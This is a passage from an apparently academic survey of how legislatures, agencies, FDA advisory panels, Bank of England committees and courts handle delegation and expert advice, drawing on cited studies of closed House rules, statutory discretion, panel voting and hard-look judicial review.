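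Bloomberg Government's *Influence Shrinks as House Limits Members' Power to Change Bills* (2026) counted 95 closed rules in 2025. When Roll Call's *House Republicans break record for closed rules in single Congress* (2018) appeared, the record for one year was 58, set in 2017. The *2025 Year in Review* (2025) by the Rules Committee's Republican majority does not give the number of closed rules, but it reports that the committee processed 3,706 amendments and allowed 730, or 20 per cent. This matches Bloomberg Government's estimate that the committee blocked about 80 per cent.

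The only count for 2026 so far is partisan. House Rules Committee Democrats put the total since January 2025 at 117 with ten months of the Congress left, which would be around March 2026. The total for the whole previous Congress was 115. The committee publishes its official survey at the end of each Congress, so the next should appear around January 2027.

### Party control or protection of expertise?

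Members of both parties attribute closed rules to party control. Virginia Foxx, the Republican who chairs the Rules Committee, told Bloomberg Government that a narrow margin forces the majority to be "extremely careful" about bills and amendments. Chip Roy, another Republican on the committee, said that a clearly partisan bill in a House with a three-seat majority will be closed to amendment, and that Democrats would do the same. On May 20, 2026, a rule that closed three bills to amendment passed the House by one vote, 208–207, according to Legilist.

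Narrow majorities may help explain the jump in 2025, but they cannot explain the whole trend. Closed rules became more common under both parties, whether majorities were wide or narrow. In 2009–10, when the Democrats had a majority of nearly 80 seats, the Rules Committee issued no open rules.

Leaders also told Bloomberg Government that many recent measures could not be amended or attracted no amendments. The committee's review of 2025 partly supports this. It lists 25 measures under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn an agency's regulation by passing a resolution whose wording is fixed by law. But even if all 25 had closed rules, removing them would lower the closed share only from 84 to about 80 per cent. Closed rules may also cause the lack of amendments, since members have little reason to draft changes that the committee will not allow.

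In its official survey, the House Rules Committee describes its main job as being "the scheduling arm of the majority leadership". The Speaker chooses nine of its 13 members from the majority party, even when the House is almost evenly split. The committee's *Journal and History of Legislation* (2026) shows that all nine Republicans voted against each of the first 15 motions of 2025 to let the floor consider particular amendments.

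*How Donald Trump Stole Congress* (2025), a partisan report by the committee's Democratic staff, says that the committee blocked 89 per cent of Democratic amendments and 54 per cent of Republican ones during Johnson's time as Speaker. A committee that wanted only to protect expert drafting from clumsy changes would have little reason to treat the parties so differently, unless Democratic amendments were much worse. The pattern was less lopsided in 2011–12, when Democrats sponsored 60 per cent of the amendments that structured rules allowed under a Republican majority, though leaders risk little by allowing amendments they expect to fail.

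An informational theorist could reply that Gilligan and Krehbiel's model concerns committee bills, so leaders' use of closed rules for other bills does not count against it. Even the Democratic staff report accepts that closed rules can protect "carefully crafted compromise legislation". Structured rules could protect expertise too. According to the Congressional Research Service, when members submit amendments, Rules Committee staff consult the staff of the committee that handles the subject. That committee's chair and senior minority member usually testify first and say what kind of rule they want. A well-informed committee could use this process to keep out damaging amendments while the floor votes on the rest, and counts of closed rules would not include such cases.

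With this reply, the theory can still explain some special rules, perhaps including those on tax bills, but not the trend. It could explain the trend only if, since 1993, committees had become much more expert or closer to the floor in their preferences, or if research had become harder to get from them without a closed rule. The share of measures that skip committees has not fallen in a way that would suggest any of these changes. Wolfensberger puts it at 27 per cent in 2005–06, 47 per cent in 2021–22 under the Democrats, and 49 of 138 measures in the first 17 months of the next Congress under the Republicans.

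### What committees supply

Committees gather a great deal of information. In a 2023 study, Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You collected records of more than 74,000 hearings and 750,000 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. They found that some kinds of witness provide more analytical information than others, and that partisan considerations affect how much committees turn to outsiders and whom they ask. The floor therefore hears from experts the committee has already selected, and models of a single informed committee leave out this selection.

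The majority party also has more power to demand evidence. In December 2023 the House set procedures for its impeachment inquiry into President Biden. The senior Democrat on each investigating committee could issue a subpoena, an order to testify or hand over documents, only if the Republican chair agreed. If the chair refused, the Democrat could appeal to the full committee, where Republicans had a majority. An inquiry like this is more partisan than most committee work, but it shows why a committee with members from both parties may fall short of the heterogeneous committee in the models. The models assume that both sides know the state, but in this inquiry the majority could largely control what the minority found out.

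A committee's bill may also change before it reaches the floor. Some special rules are "self-executing", meaning that adopting the rule automatically amends the bill. The Bipartisan Policy Center counted 55 self-executing rules out of 149 in 2013–14, and 45 of the 55 made new changes rather than only adopting the committee's own. In 1989–90, only 16 of 90 rules were self-executing. The House Rules Committee lists 101 in 2023–24, though some of these may only have adopted committee amendments or fixed technical problems.

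These late changes weaken the bargain in Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, in which the floor votes on the bill the committee wrote. If leaders can rewrite the bill before banning amendments, they gain the influence instead, and the committee has less reason to do the research. Casey Burgat, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Bloomberg Government that the present leader-driven system "removes the incentive structure for committees to invest" in working out bipartisan compromises. If Burgat is right, closed rules of this kind may leave the House with less expertise than open rules would.

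## Statutes and panel votes: delegation and expert advice in practice

In *Delegating Powers*, Epstein and O'Halloran used major laws passed between 1947 and 1992 to test their theory of when Congress leaves details to an agency. Lavertu (2013), who later reused the data, counts 247 laws and calls the measure imperfect, but says it covers policy issues by far the best of any measure for Congress.

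Epstein and O'Halloran worked from summaries of each law's main provisions. They counted the share of provisions that let an agency decide something, and then checked the law for 14 kinds of limit on the agency, such as deadlines, spending caps and reporting duties. Their index of discretion is

(share of provisions that delegate) × (1 − share of the 14 limits present).

Suppose a farm law has 40 main provisions, 24 of which give choices to the Secretary of Agriculture, and contains 7 of the 14 limits. Its score is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

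Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress gave agencies less discretion under divided government, when the president's party did not control both chambers. This fits the ally principle. Under divided government, Congress also changed who received authority, delegating more to independent agencies, according to Wikisum's *Epstein and O'Halloran*, an archived set of graduate students' notes. Presidents in the period they studied could not dismiss the heads of such agencies at will.

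The 247 laws are weaker evidence about divided government than their number suggests, because they come from only seven periods. Washington switched between unified and divided government just six times in those years. The longest divided period, from 1981 to 1992, came after Congress had greatly enlarged its staff, so Congress may have written tighter laws then partly because it had more people to write them.

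Epstein and O'Halloran also found that Congress delegated more discretion in technically demanding fields, as the informational account predicts, but kept most of the control over tax policy. Tax law is complex too, so complexity cannot be the whole explanation. Members have a reason to write tax breaks themselves because they can win credit from voters for them. Congress also had a tax committee with a strong reputation for expertise, and Epstein and O'Halloran's theory predicts less delegation where the committee can do the work well.

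*How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies?* covers a longer period, 1947 to 2016, and finds that more than 99 per cent of significant laws delegate some authority, so it is more useful to study how much a law delegates than whether it does. Farhang (2021) finds that as the parties polarized, Congress put a growing volume of regulatory policy into fewer laws and increasingly designed them to limit the power of agencies and the president.

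### Control takes capacity

When US states set up managed care for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, Idaho passed a short, general law that left the design to an agency, while Texas passed a longer one that specified much of the system. John Huber and Charles Shipan tried to explain such differences in their 2002 book, *Deliberate Discretion?*. Their main measure was the length of a law, because they reasoned that longer laws give more detailed instructions and leave an agency less room. They also checked what the extra words contained, and Wikisum's *Huber and Shipan* reports that most of them specified policy rather than procedures.

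A legislature that distrusts an agency has a reason to write a long law, but needs the time, staff and knowledge to do so. Huber and Shipan used legislators' pay to measure this capacity, because well-paid members can work on legislation full time. Conflict with the executive led to more detailed Medicaid laws where legislators had the capacity to write them. A part-time legislature that distrusted its governor just as much could still pass a vague law.

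Their theory also includes disagreement between the two chambers, which makes a detailed law harder to pass, and other means of control, which make one less necessary. Their case study of Michigan could not test the effect of capacity because the state's capacity did not change during the period. The evidence on capacity therefore comes from comparing places, but states with well-paid legislators also tend to be larger and richer, with more complicated health systems to regulate.

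*Checks in the Balance* (2021), by Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower, centres on legislative capacity in Congress and the states. They argue that a legislature needs resources as well as formal powers to restrain an executive it disagrees with, and that low-capacity legislatures struggle to do so through oversight or limits on discretion. This changes how to read Epstein and O'Halloran's result. Divided government gives Congress a motive to limit agencies, but a Congress that had lost enough staff and expertise might still delegate broadly to an administration it distrusted.

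Outside pressure seems to have little effect on how much legislatures delegate. Walters and Ash (2023) found that when courts enforce the nondelegation doctrine, which forbids legislatures to hand over their lawmaking power, they can reduce later delegation, but the effect is weak, both in absolute terms and relative to other factors. One reason could be that legislatures lack the staff to write more detailed laws, and a court ruling does not provide them.

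### What word counts and coded provisions miss

In the models, discretion is a range of permitted policies, such as any amount of aid up to $9 billion. Epstein and O'Halloran's index does not measure that range. A provision that lets the Secretary set all crop payments counts the same as one that lets the Secretary choose the date of a report. A spending cap counts as one limit whether it is too high to bind or so low that it leaves no choice. Bolton and Thrower blame the difficulty of measuring discretion for the slow progress in testing theories of delegation.

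Length has a different problem as a measure of control. A law can become more detailed and delegate more at the same time, but a word count would show only the tighter control. *Legislating for Litigation* examines significant regulatory laws passed between 1947 and 2008. In the parts that relied heavily on private lawsuits for enforcement, Congress wrote about twice as much detail and was also much more likely to give an agency the power to make rules.

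Randazzo, Waterman and Fix studied state supreme court votes from 1995 to 1998 and found that longer statutes limited the discretion of liberal judges but made it easier for conservative judges to vote according to their ideology. If agency officials behave similarly, a longer statute could reduce discretion under one administration and increase it under the next.

Software can now identify which actor a law requires ("shall") or permits ("may") to do something. It matches human coders better than simple counts of such verbs do, though it still makes a fair number of errors. Even perfect coding of the text would leave out informal control, such as a committee chair's threat to cut an agency's budget, and could not show whether the agency knew θ or used what it knew. The statutes support the theory's predictions about when legislatures delegate, but they cannot show that delegation produced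 better-informed policy.

### How often the FDA follows its panels

Research on expert panels comes closer to measuring what delegation is supposed to provide. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs, asks advisory committees of outside experts for advice on some of its hardest decisions. A committee spends about a day hearing from the company and FDA scientists, then votes in public, though the vote does not bind the agency.

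In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) reviewed 409 meetings on human drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's eventual action matched the panel's vote in 88 per cent of the cases they could compare. For new drugs, the rate of agreement depends on how long after the vote one measures it.

| Panel's vote on a new drug | FDA agreed after one year | FDA agreed by November 2022 |
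|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

By the later date, the FDA had approved a third of the drugs that panels had voted against. The median approval for these drugs came 700 days after the vote, compared with 74 days after a favourable vote. Companies may have produced better evidence in the meantime, so many of these approvals did not necessarily overrule the panel on the facts it had seen. The FDA rarely called the panel back to consider the new evidence.

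Agreement is also weak evidence of influence. Panel members read the FDA's own review of the drug before they vote. In Newham and Midjord's voting data (*Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, 2021), a favourable FDA review was associated with an 18-point rise in the chance that a member voted yes, and an unfavourable one with a 14-point fall. Some of the agreement therefore probably comes from the agency influencing the panel, and some arises because both looked at the same trial results. Daval and colleagues add that the FDA may organize a committee to favour the decision it wants.

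The FDA has sought advice from its advisory committees less often, with meetings falling from 50 in 2012 to 18 in both 2020 and 2021. Since July 2025 it has also held "expert panels" outside the advisory committee system. At the first, on hormone therapy for menopause, speakers gave their views in turn, and nobody asked them to deliberate or make a recommendation. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports Daval and Kesselheim's criticism that the FDA appears to choose many speakers because their views are already known, and so seeks advice "after it has decided what to do". A principal learns little from speakers chosen for views it already knows. The National Center for Health Research quotes its president's complaint that the agency announced the menopause panel only days in advance.

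The FDA's formal committees were still meeting in 2026 and sometimes departed from the agency's earlier decisions. In June, one unanimously backed a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA had declined to review earlier in the year (Alvarado 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). In July, another supported a melanoma drug that the agency had rejected twice, although agency scientists still had concerns (Gardner 2026, *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*). A third narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides, though *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler 2026) reports that substantive evidence of their benefits and safety was lacking. The vote on two of them was 8–6 with one abstention (RAPS 2026, *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*).

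Also in July, a panel voted 9–3 that Capricor had not shown substantial evidence that its cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy worked (Fidler 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). The FDA rejected the therapy in November. pharmaphorum's *FDA follows experts' advice and blocks Capricor DMD therapy* (2026) presents this as the agency taking its panel's advice. But the FDA accused the company of "serious data integrity violations" (Wu 2026, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*) and might have rejected the therapy for that reason whatever the panel had said.

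The panels' principal also keeps changing. Gardner (2026) reported on December 1, in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*, that some analysts expected the FDA to have no full-time chief for the rest of President Trump's term. In the models, advisers know what the principal wants, but this is harder to know when it is unclear who will lead the agency.

### Voting in turn and voting at once

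Until August 2007, FDA panel members voted aloud, one after another. They now press electronic buttons at the same time and explain their votes afterwards. The agency made the change so that early votes would not influence later ones.

The worry was that advisers who vote in turn would herd. Suppose each adviser's evidence is right 70 per cent of the time, and the first two vote yes. If the third adviser's evidence favours no, two of the three pieces of evidence still point to yes, so the third votes yes. The fourth learns nothing from that vote and faces the same choice, as does every later adviser. If the first two had misleading evidence, the panel is unanimously wrong. When eleven advisers vote in turn and use their own evidence to break ties, the majority is right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent when all vote on their own evidence.

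Newham and Midjord looked for herding in 10,466 votes cast between 1996 and 2014. Panels were unanimous on 48 per cent of questions when members voted in turn and on 29 per cent when they voted simultaneously. That drop alone does not prove herding, because the later drugs may have been harder to judge, so they fitted a model in which some members vote only on their own assessment and others also consider earlier votes. The simultaneous votes show how members behave when they cannot see other votes, and the exact order of the sequential votes helps to show who followed whom.

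An estimated 48 per cent of members were willing to follow earlier votes. But earlier votes changed a member's vote in only about 9 per cent of cases, because the member's own assessment usually agreed with them or was strong enough to outweigh them. Temporary members were more willing to follow than regular ones (55 per cent compared with 38 per cent). In simulations, simultaneous voting made panels more accurate, especially when each member's evidence was poor.

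Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou give a different explanation in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, which covers 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016. They argue that members who will not see others' votes have more reason to question one another beforehand. Using software to measure the range of meaning in the words spoken at each meeting, they found that discussions became broader after the voting rule changed. Once they accounted for this breadth, the rule had no statistically significant direct effect on unanimity. After the change, panels also recommended fewer drugs that the FDA later withdrew or gave its most serious warning.

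Their case against herding is not conclusive, because a controversial drug can produce both a wide-ranging discussion and a split vote. Every panel also changed its voting rule on the same day, so there is no comparison group. In addition, Congress tightened the rules on conflicts of interest in 2007. *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees* finds little sign that members vote for their financial interests, but it does find that average expertise fell sharply once Congress effectively excluded members with such interests. Less expert members would disagree more often even if nobody had herded. Either explanation is still a reason to prefer simultaneous voting, and a panel could easily have had both problems.

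### Expertise and preferences at the Bank of England

Interest-rate committees are a better test of strategic voting because their votes decide policy. The Bank of England's committee has nine members, five of them senior Bank officials ("internal" members) and four appointed from outside. At least one member dissented in 64 per cent of the meetings that Hansen, McMahon and Velasco Rivera (2014) studied in *Preferences or private assessments on a monetary policy committee?*.

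Formal votes on other committees can also hide disagreement. The University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) recounts how researchers have had to read decades of US Federal Reserve meeting transcripts to find out which policies members preferred.

Hansen and colleagues used 142 Bank of England meetings between 1997 and 2009 to separate what members wanted from what they knew. They treated each meeting as a choice between a higher and a lower rate, one of which was right. A member who especially dislikes inflation votes for the higher rate more often, whichever rate is right. A more expert member votes for the higher rate more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. Nobody can observe which rate was right, so Hansen and colleagues inferred it from the pattern of votes, market prices and a survey of economists before each meeting.

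The table gives their estimates, with preferences converted into the probability at which a member would want the higher rate.

| | Internal members | External members |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in a member's private evidence (smaller is better) | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Probability needed, if members vote sincerely | 35% | 66% |
| Probability needed, if members vote strategically | 46% | 49% |

If each member voted as though that vote alone decided the rate, internal members were better informed than external members and much keener on higher rates. If members voted strategically, internal members were still better informed, but the two groups had almost the same preferences.

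In the most uncertain meetings, a single internal member would be right about 90 per cent of the time. A committee of five would do about nine percentage points better, and four more internal members would add only one to three points. Matching those five would take about 30 people with little expertise, each right about 69 per cent of the time. Adding external members to balance the internal members' preferences brought no gain on average.

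These simulations assume that members' private errors are independent. But five officials who rely on the same staff models probably make some of the same mistakes. If so, a small internal committee is less accurate than the estimates imply, and outsiders may be more useful.

### Pivotal voting outside the laboratory

A strategic voter considers what the others must know if his or her own vote is pivotal. To test whether members of the Bank's committee do this, Hansen and colleagues predicted votes from meetings they had left out of their estimates. The sincere model did slightly better than the strategic one each time, with an average error 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points smaller. This result does not support the claim that members vote strategically. The laboratory juries voted strategically mainly under unanimity, a rule that neither the Bank nor the FDA's panels use.

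FDA panel members learned from colleagues' votes when they could see them. This is easier than imagining how colleagues would vote in the one case where a member's own vote matters. It is also hard to define when a vote is pivotal on these panels, since the FDA sees the whole tally and can treat 9–3 differently from 8–6.

The theory's claim that discussion can matter more than the voting threshold has better support. In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) modelled how FDA panels learned from questions and answers between 2007 and 2020. Cutting discussion time generally made recommendations much less accurate. Changing how many members must agree to end the discussion helped some panels and hurt others.

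They estimate that seven of 15 committees make the right recommendation more than 80 per cent of the time, and four less than half the time. The weak results come almost entirely from preferences rather than poor information. Each of the four does very well at either approving good drugs or rejecting bad ones, and badly at the other. These figures depend heavily on the model, because no one can directly observe whether a drug deserved approval.

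Members who are rarely pivotal may also vote to satisfy themselves or the people they represent. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* develops this idea with FDA panels as an example. Newham and Midjord estimate that consumer representatives wanted to be 67 per cent sure before voting yes, while patient representatives needed to be only 49 per cent sure, which is consistent with this idea. But the two groups may have weighed the two kinds of error differently, in which case they would have voted as they did even if each vote had decided the matter.

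## Court review: making agencies give reasons

People harmed by a US agency's rule can usually challenge it in court, before judges who know far less about the subject than the agency does. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a court must strike down agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In the models' terms, the court is the principal, but it can only uphold or reject the rule. Judges mostly decide by examining the agency's reasons rather than the policy's merits. The demanding version of this is called hard-look review.

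### Held to the reasons it gave

Courts must also judge an agency's action by the reasons the agency gave when it acted, a rule that comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). While the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was reviewing plans to reorganize a utility holding company, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares. The SEC found that they had paid a fair price and hidden nothing, but it refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company, as other holders could. The reason it gave was that earlier court decisions prohibited such purchases.

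The Supreme Court found that they did not. The SEC's lawyers also argued, more persuasively, that the agency's long experience showed the danger of letting managers trade while they controlled the timing of a reorganization. The Court would not uphold the order on that ground, because the SEC had not relied on it when making its decision. The SEC reconsidered and refused the managers again, and in 1947 the Supreme Court reversed a lower court that had ruled against the agency.

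*The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* explains that courts are less strict with Congress and lower courts than they are with agencies, and can uphold a decision by Congress or a lower court on grounds it never stated. Without the Chenery rule, an agency could act with little explanation and leave its lawyers to find the best defence after seeing the objections.

The leading case on what counts as an adequate reason concerns car safety. In 1977 the Department of Transportation required car makers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts. Its safety agency, NHTSA, estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and assumed that 60 per cent of new cars would have airbags. By 1981 the makers planned to use automatic belts in about 99 per cent of cars, and owners could easily detach most of these belts permanently. NHTSA, now under a new administration, withdrew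 the rule after concluding that it would cost about $1 billion and might save few lives.

Insurance companies sued, and in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that NHTSA had ignored an obvious alternative. If detachable belts were the problem, the agency could have required airbags, which it still considered effective, but its statement never discussed doing so. Lawyers defending the withdrawal offered reasons, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but the Court followed *Chenery* and refused to consider them.

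The justices split 5–4 over the detachable belts. In surveys, drivers with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as drivers with ordinary ones. NHTSA thought these drivers were unusual, and the Court left that judgment to the agency. But the majority wanted the agency to explain why people who wore a belt only sometimes would not leave an automatic one attached. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the other four, found the agency's explanation adequate and added that a change of administration was a reasonable basis for reappraising a programme. The Department of Transportation later adopted a new standard that phased in automatic protection from September 1986, according to a U.S. Department of Justice brief.

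### Learning from the cost of an explanation

The justices could see that NHTSA had failed to discuss airbags without understanding the technology. Most gaps are harder to see, and agencies have lawyers who can write a plausible defence of almost any decision. *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review* (Stephenson 2006) quotes critics including Martin Shapiro, who wrote that courts "cannot take a hard look at materials they cannot understand".

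Stephenson argues that reasons can inform judges even if the critics are right that judges understand nothing in the record. A thorough explanation uses staff time that the agency could spend on other things, and a judge can tell a record that took thousands of hours from one that interns put together in two days. An agency that goes to such trouble must value the rule highly. If the agency and the court share some goals, the court is then more likely to want the rule too.

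Suppose a rule is worth 10 to an agency when the need for it is strong and 2 when the need is weak, and the court wants it only when the need is strong. If writing an adequate explanation imposes a burden of 5 on the agency, the agency gains 5 overall by explaining a needed rule and would lose 3 by explaining an unneeded one. It therefore explains only needed rules, and the court can safely uphold any rule that comes with an adequate explanation. If the burden is only 1, the agency gains by explaining both kinds of rule, so the court can't tell from the explanation whether a rule is needed.

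Any required effort between 2 and 10 separates the two kinds of rule. A level just above 2 is best, since any more is wasted, and above 10 the agency issues no rules at all. The signal also depends on the agency valuing a rule more when it is needed. If its officials were so committed that the rule was worth 10 to them whether or not it was needed, no level of effort would separate the two.

The burden of explaining a rule also affects whether the agency investigates how strong the need is. Suppose strong and weak need are equally likely, and the court upholds every adequately explained rule. An agency that does not know which it faces expects the rule to be worth 6. If the burden of explaining is 5, it can issue the rule and gain 1 on average. If it knew the facts, it would issue the rule only when the need was strong and gain 2.5 on average, so knowing is worth 1.5.

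| Cost of an adequate explanation | Rules an informed agency issues | Most the agency will pay to learn the need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needed and unneeded | 0 |
| 5 | Needed only | 1.5 |
| 6 | Needed only | 2 |
| 8 | Needed only | 1 |
| 11 | None | 0 |

A court that demands more explanation therefore makes the agency better informed, but only up to a point. Once the cost of explanation exceeds 6, an uninformed agency would leave things as they are, and as the cost rises further, the agency has less reason to study a rule it will probably not issue.

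In Stephenson's example, OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, is considering a limit on a pollutant that would save between 0 and 20 lives a year, with every number equally likely. OSHA knows the number, but the court does not. OSHA considers the limit worthwhile if it saves at least 12 lives, while the court would require 18. If OSHA issues the rule, the court can infer that it saves between 12 and 20 lives, or 16 on average, which is not enough. But if the court can see that OSHA put in effort that it would make only to save four more lives, the court can infer that the rule saves at least 16 lives, or 18 on average, and upholds it.

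OSHA never issues rules that would save between 12 and 16 lives, because explaining them isn't worth the effort. Critics of hard-look review call this kind of loss "ossification". Stephenson replies that it may be what the court wants, since a fully informed court would have rejected those rules. OSHA still issues rules that save 16 or 17 lives, which such a court would also have rejected. A court whose views are closer to the agency's needs less persuading. If OSHA required a rule to save at least 6 lives and the court required at least 12, the court would uphold the rule with no explanation, because rules that save between 6 and 20 lives save 13 on average.

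The signal is weaker when the agency has motives that the court considers irrelevant. Suppose OSHA also gains politically from the rule, by an amount it values as much as saving between 0 and 20 lives. It acts if the lives saved and the political gain total at least 10, while the court counts only lives and requires 15. OSHA would need to put in effort worth 15 lives to persuade the court. Stephenson puts the figure at 10, but that calculation treats all totals as equally likely, when middling totals are more likely than extreme ones. Effort worth 10 would raise the court's estimate to only about 13 lives.

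If explanations work as signals, an agency that learns to write them with less effort gains only until judges notice. After that, it has to write more to show the same commitment. Judges sometimes remark on length. In 1993, an appeals court that upheld an OSHA rule observed that the rule and its reasons filled 178 densely packed pages. But a judge who believed that long records contain better evidence might have written the same thing. Stephenson leaves others to test which account is right.

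### Reasons that opponents can check

An explanation that takes little effort can still be informative if someone can check it. Suppose the agency whose explanation takes 1 unit of effort must also publish its data. If the rule's opponents expose a false claim of strong need more than half the time, an unneeded rule is worth less than 1 unit to the agency on average, so explaining it isn't worth the effort. The agency then explains only needed rules, as it did when an explanation took 5 units. The judge only has to recognize a flaw once an opponent has pointed it out.

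Federal appeals courts have built this kind of checking into their case law. *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (Pierce 2026) lists three of their requirements: an agency's proposal must foreshadow its final rule, and the agency must disclose the data it relies on and answer well-supported criticism. The Chenery rule also helps by stopping the agency from changing its reasons after opponents have refuted them.

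Opponents in this system resemble the second member of a heterogeneous committee, except that they can point to evidence as well as make claims. This matters because, in laboratory experiments, competition between advisers helped more when the advisers could not lie.

Opponents may also defeat good rules. Thomas McGarity, another critic whom Stephenson cites, complained that regulated companies hire consultants and lawyers to attack every detail, and that agencies are afraid to leave any attack unanswered. In the example, the agency would still explain a needed rule unless opponents defeated such rules more than nine times in ten, but the public would lose every needed rule that opponents defeated.

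In 1987, Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast described another use for disclosure. An agency that must announce its plans and take comments cannot surprise Congress with a finished policy. Groups that stand to lose hear about the plan early and complain to their representatives, who can intervene before the agency has built support for it. Judges only have to check that the agency followed the procedure, so they do not need to understand the policy. This complements the limits on discretion that a legislature sets in advance, because the legislature does not have to foresee the problem. However, it works best for organized groups, and McCubbins, Noll and Weingast thought legislators chose procedures partly to favour the groups that had backed the law.

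An agency can give a well-supported reason for a decision that is not its real reason. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court reviewed a plan to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. But documents showed that Ross had wanted the question long before the Justice Department asked for it, and that Commerce officials had looked for another department to make the request. The Court accepted that the evidence could have justified the question, but ruled 5–4 that the stated reason seemed contrived and sent the decision back. The census went ahead without the question.

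*Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court* places the case in a wider shift toward using court review to keep officials politically accountable for their choices. The ruling is a limited check on honesty because the challengers had documents from outside the agency's usual record, which courts seldom let challengers obtain. Officials who expect such a search might give their true reasons, or they might write less down.

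### How often agencies win

*Deference Realities* (2026) used language models to search about 500,000 published cases for rulings on how agencies interpret their statutes, and to code those rulings. It also reports earlier counts by Barnett and Walker and by Eskridge and Baer. Gersen and Vermeule, in *Thin Rationality Review*, counted Supreme Court cases in which someone called an agency's decision arbitrary.

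| Court and question | Source | Years | Agency won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals courts, interpretation | *Deference Realities* | 1920–2020 | 58% |
| Appeals courts, interpretation | Barnett and Walker | 2003–2013 | 71% |
| Supreme Court, interpretation | *Deference Realities* | 1920–2020 | 50% |
| Supreme Court, interpretation | Eskridge and Baer | 1984–2006 | 69% |
| Supreme Court, arbitrariness | Gersen and Vermeule | From the 1982 term | 92% of 64 |

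These rates are a poor measure of how strict review is, because agencies adjust to it. *Deference Realities* illustrates this with a model in which an agency chooses how boldly to read a statute, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then draws a judge at random. Each judge upholds readings up to some point on the scale, with every point equally likely. The agency does best at 0.5, where it wins half its cases. If all judges became more lenient by 0.2, an agency that kept to 0.5 would win 70 per cent. But it would do better to move to 0.6 and win 60 per cent, so its win rate would rise by 10 percentage points rather than 20. In Stephenson's model, too, a stricter court need not strike down more rules, because agencies drop the weak ones beforehand.

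The judges' party also affects the result. In *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review*, Miles and Sunstein (2008) found that Democratic appointees were far more likely to strike down conservative agency decisions as arbitrary than liberal ones, and that Republican appointees did the reverse. The pattern was strongest on panels whose three judges were all appointees of the same party. The data, described in *Depoliticizing Administrative Law* (Sunstein and Miles 2009), covered 653 appeals court cases from 1996 to 2006 involving the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the National Labor Relations Board. A decision usually counted as liberal if a company challenged it and as conservative if a union or public interest group did.

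The method is crude, and 94 per cent of the labour board's decisions counted as liberal, so the evidence on conservative decisions comes mostly from the EPA. But courts assign judges to panels at random, so differences in the cases are unlikely to explain the gap. An agency that cannot predict its panel does not know how much explanation will be enough. Sunstein and Miles think that panels with appointees of both parties would greatly reduce political voting, but that a rule requiring them would be hard to administer. In a reply, Strauss suggests that they may have blamed State Farm for a problem that merely appears in cases where courts apply it.

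### Does review slow agencies down?

In 1992 an appeals court struck down an OSHA rule that set exposure limits for 428 workplace chemicals. The court acknowledged that OSHA lacked the resources to analyse each chemical in detail, but held that the law required it to. Cases like this persuaded many legal scholars that hard-look review had made rulemaking too slow and expensive.

Broader studies find a smaller effect. William Jordan, whose work Stephenson cites, found that court defeats seldom stopped agencies from achieving their main goals. Rossi surveyed decisions by the federal energy regulator in 1994 and found some evidence that review hampers policymaking, but rejected the stronger claim that it paralyses agencies. Jason and Susan Yackee measured the number and speed of federal rules from 1950 to 1990 and considered the evidence for ossification mixed and fairly weak.

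None of these studies can count the rules that agencies never proposed, as Jordan acknowledged. Agencies may also switch to methods that courts review less closely. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued that NHTSA did this when it turned from new safety standards to recalls of defective cars. Recalls can fix a known defect, but they do not require the agency to work out and publish what would make all cars safer.

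### The case for lighter review

Gersen and Vermeule argue that courts should ask only whether an agency had some reason for what it did. Agencies have limited time and information, and more research is not always worth the delay. If two exposure limits look equally good and a study to choose between them would take five years, a sensible agency picks one. It has a good reason to choose now but none for preferring that limit to the other, so a demanding court might call the choice arbitrary.

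They also believe that the Supreme Court already reviews agencies lightly, citing the 92 per cent success rate. That figure is weak evidence because the Court chooses its cases and agencies prepare for review. The argument about limited time is stronger. In the earlier example, a court that raises the cost of explaining above 6 makes the agency less willing to learn. But review can also be too light. If an explanation takes almost no effort and opponents cannot check it, the court learns only that the agency wanted the rule.

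### What recent rulings change

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the Chevron doctrine, under which courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may give weight to an agency's view if it is persuasive. Because a reasonable reading is no longer enough, agencies have more reason to disclose the facts and experience behind their readings. Agencies must still explain their policy choices, as they did before the ruling. The ruling may not change results much, since *Deference Realities* found no substantial change in agencies' success in the appeals courts after the Court introduced the doctrine in 1984.

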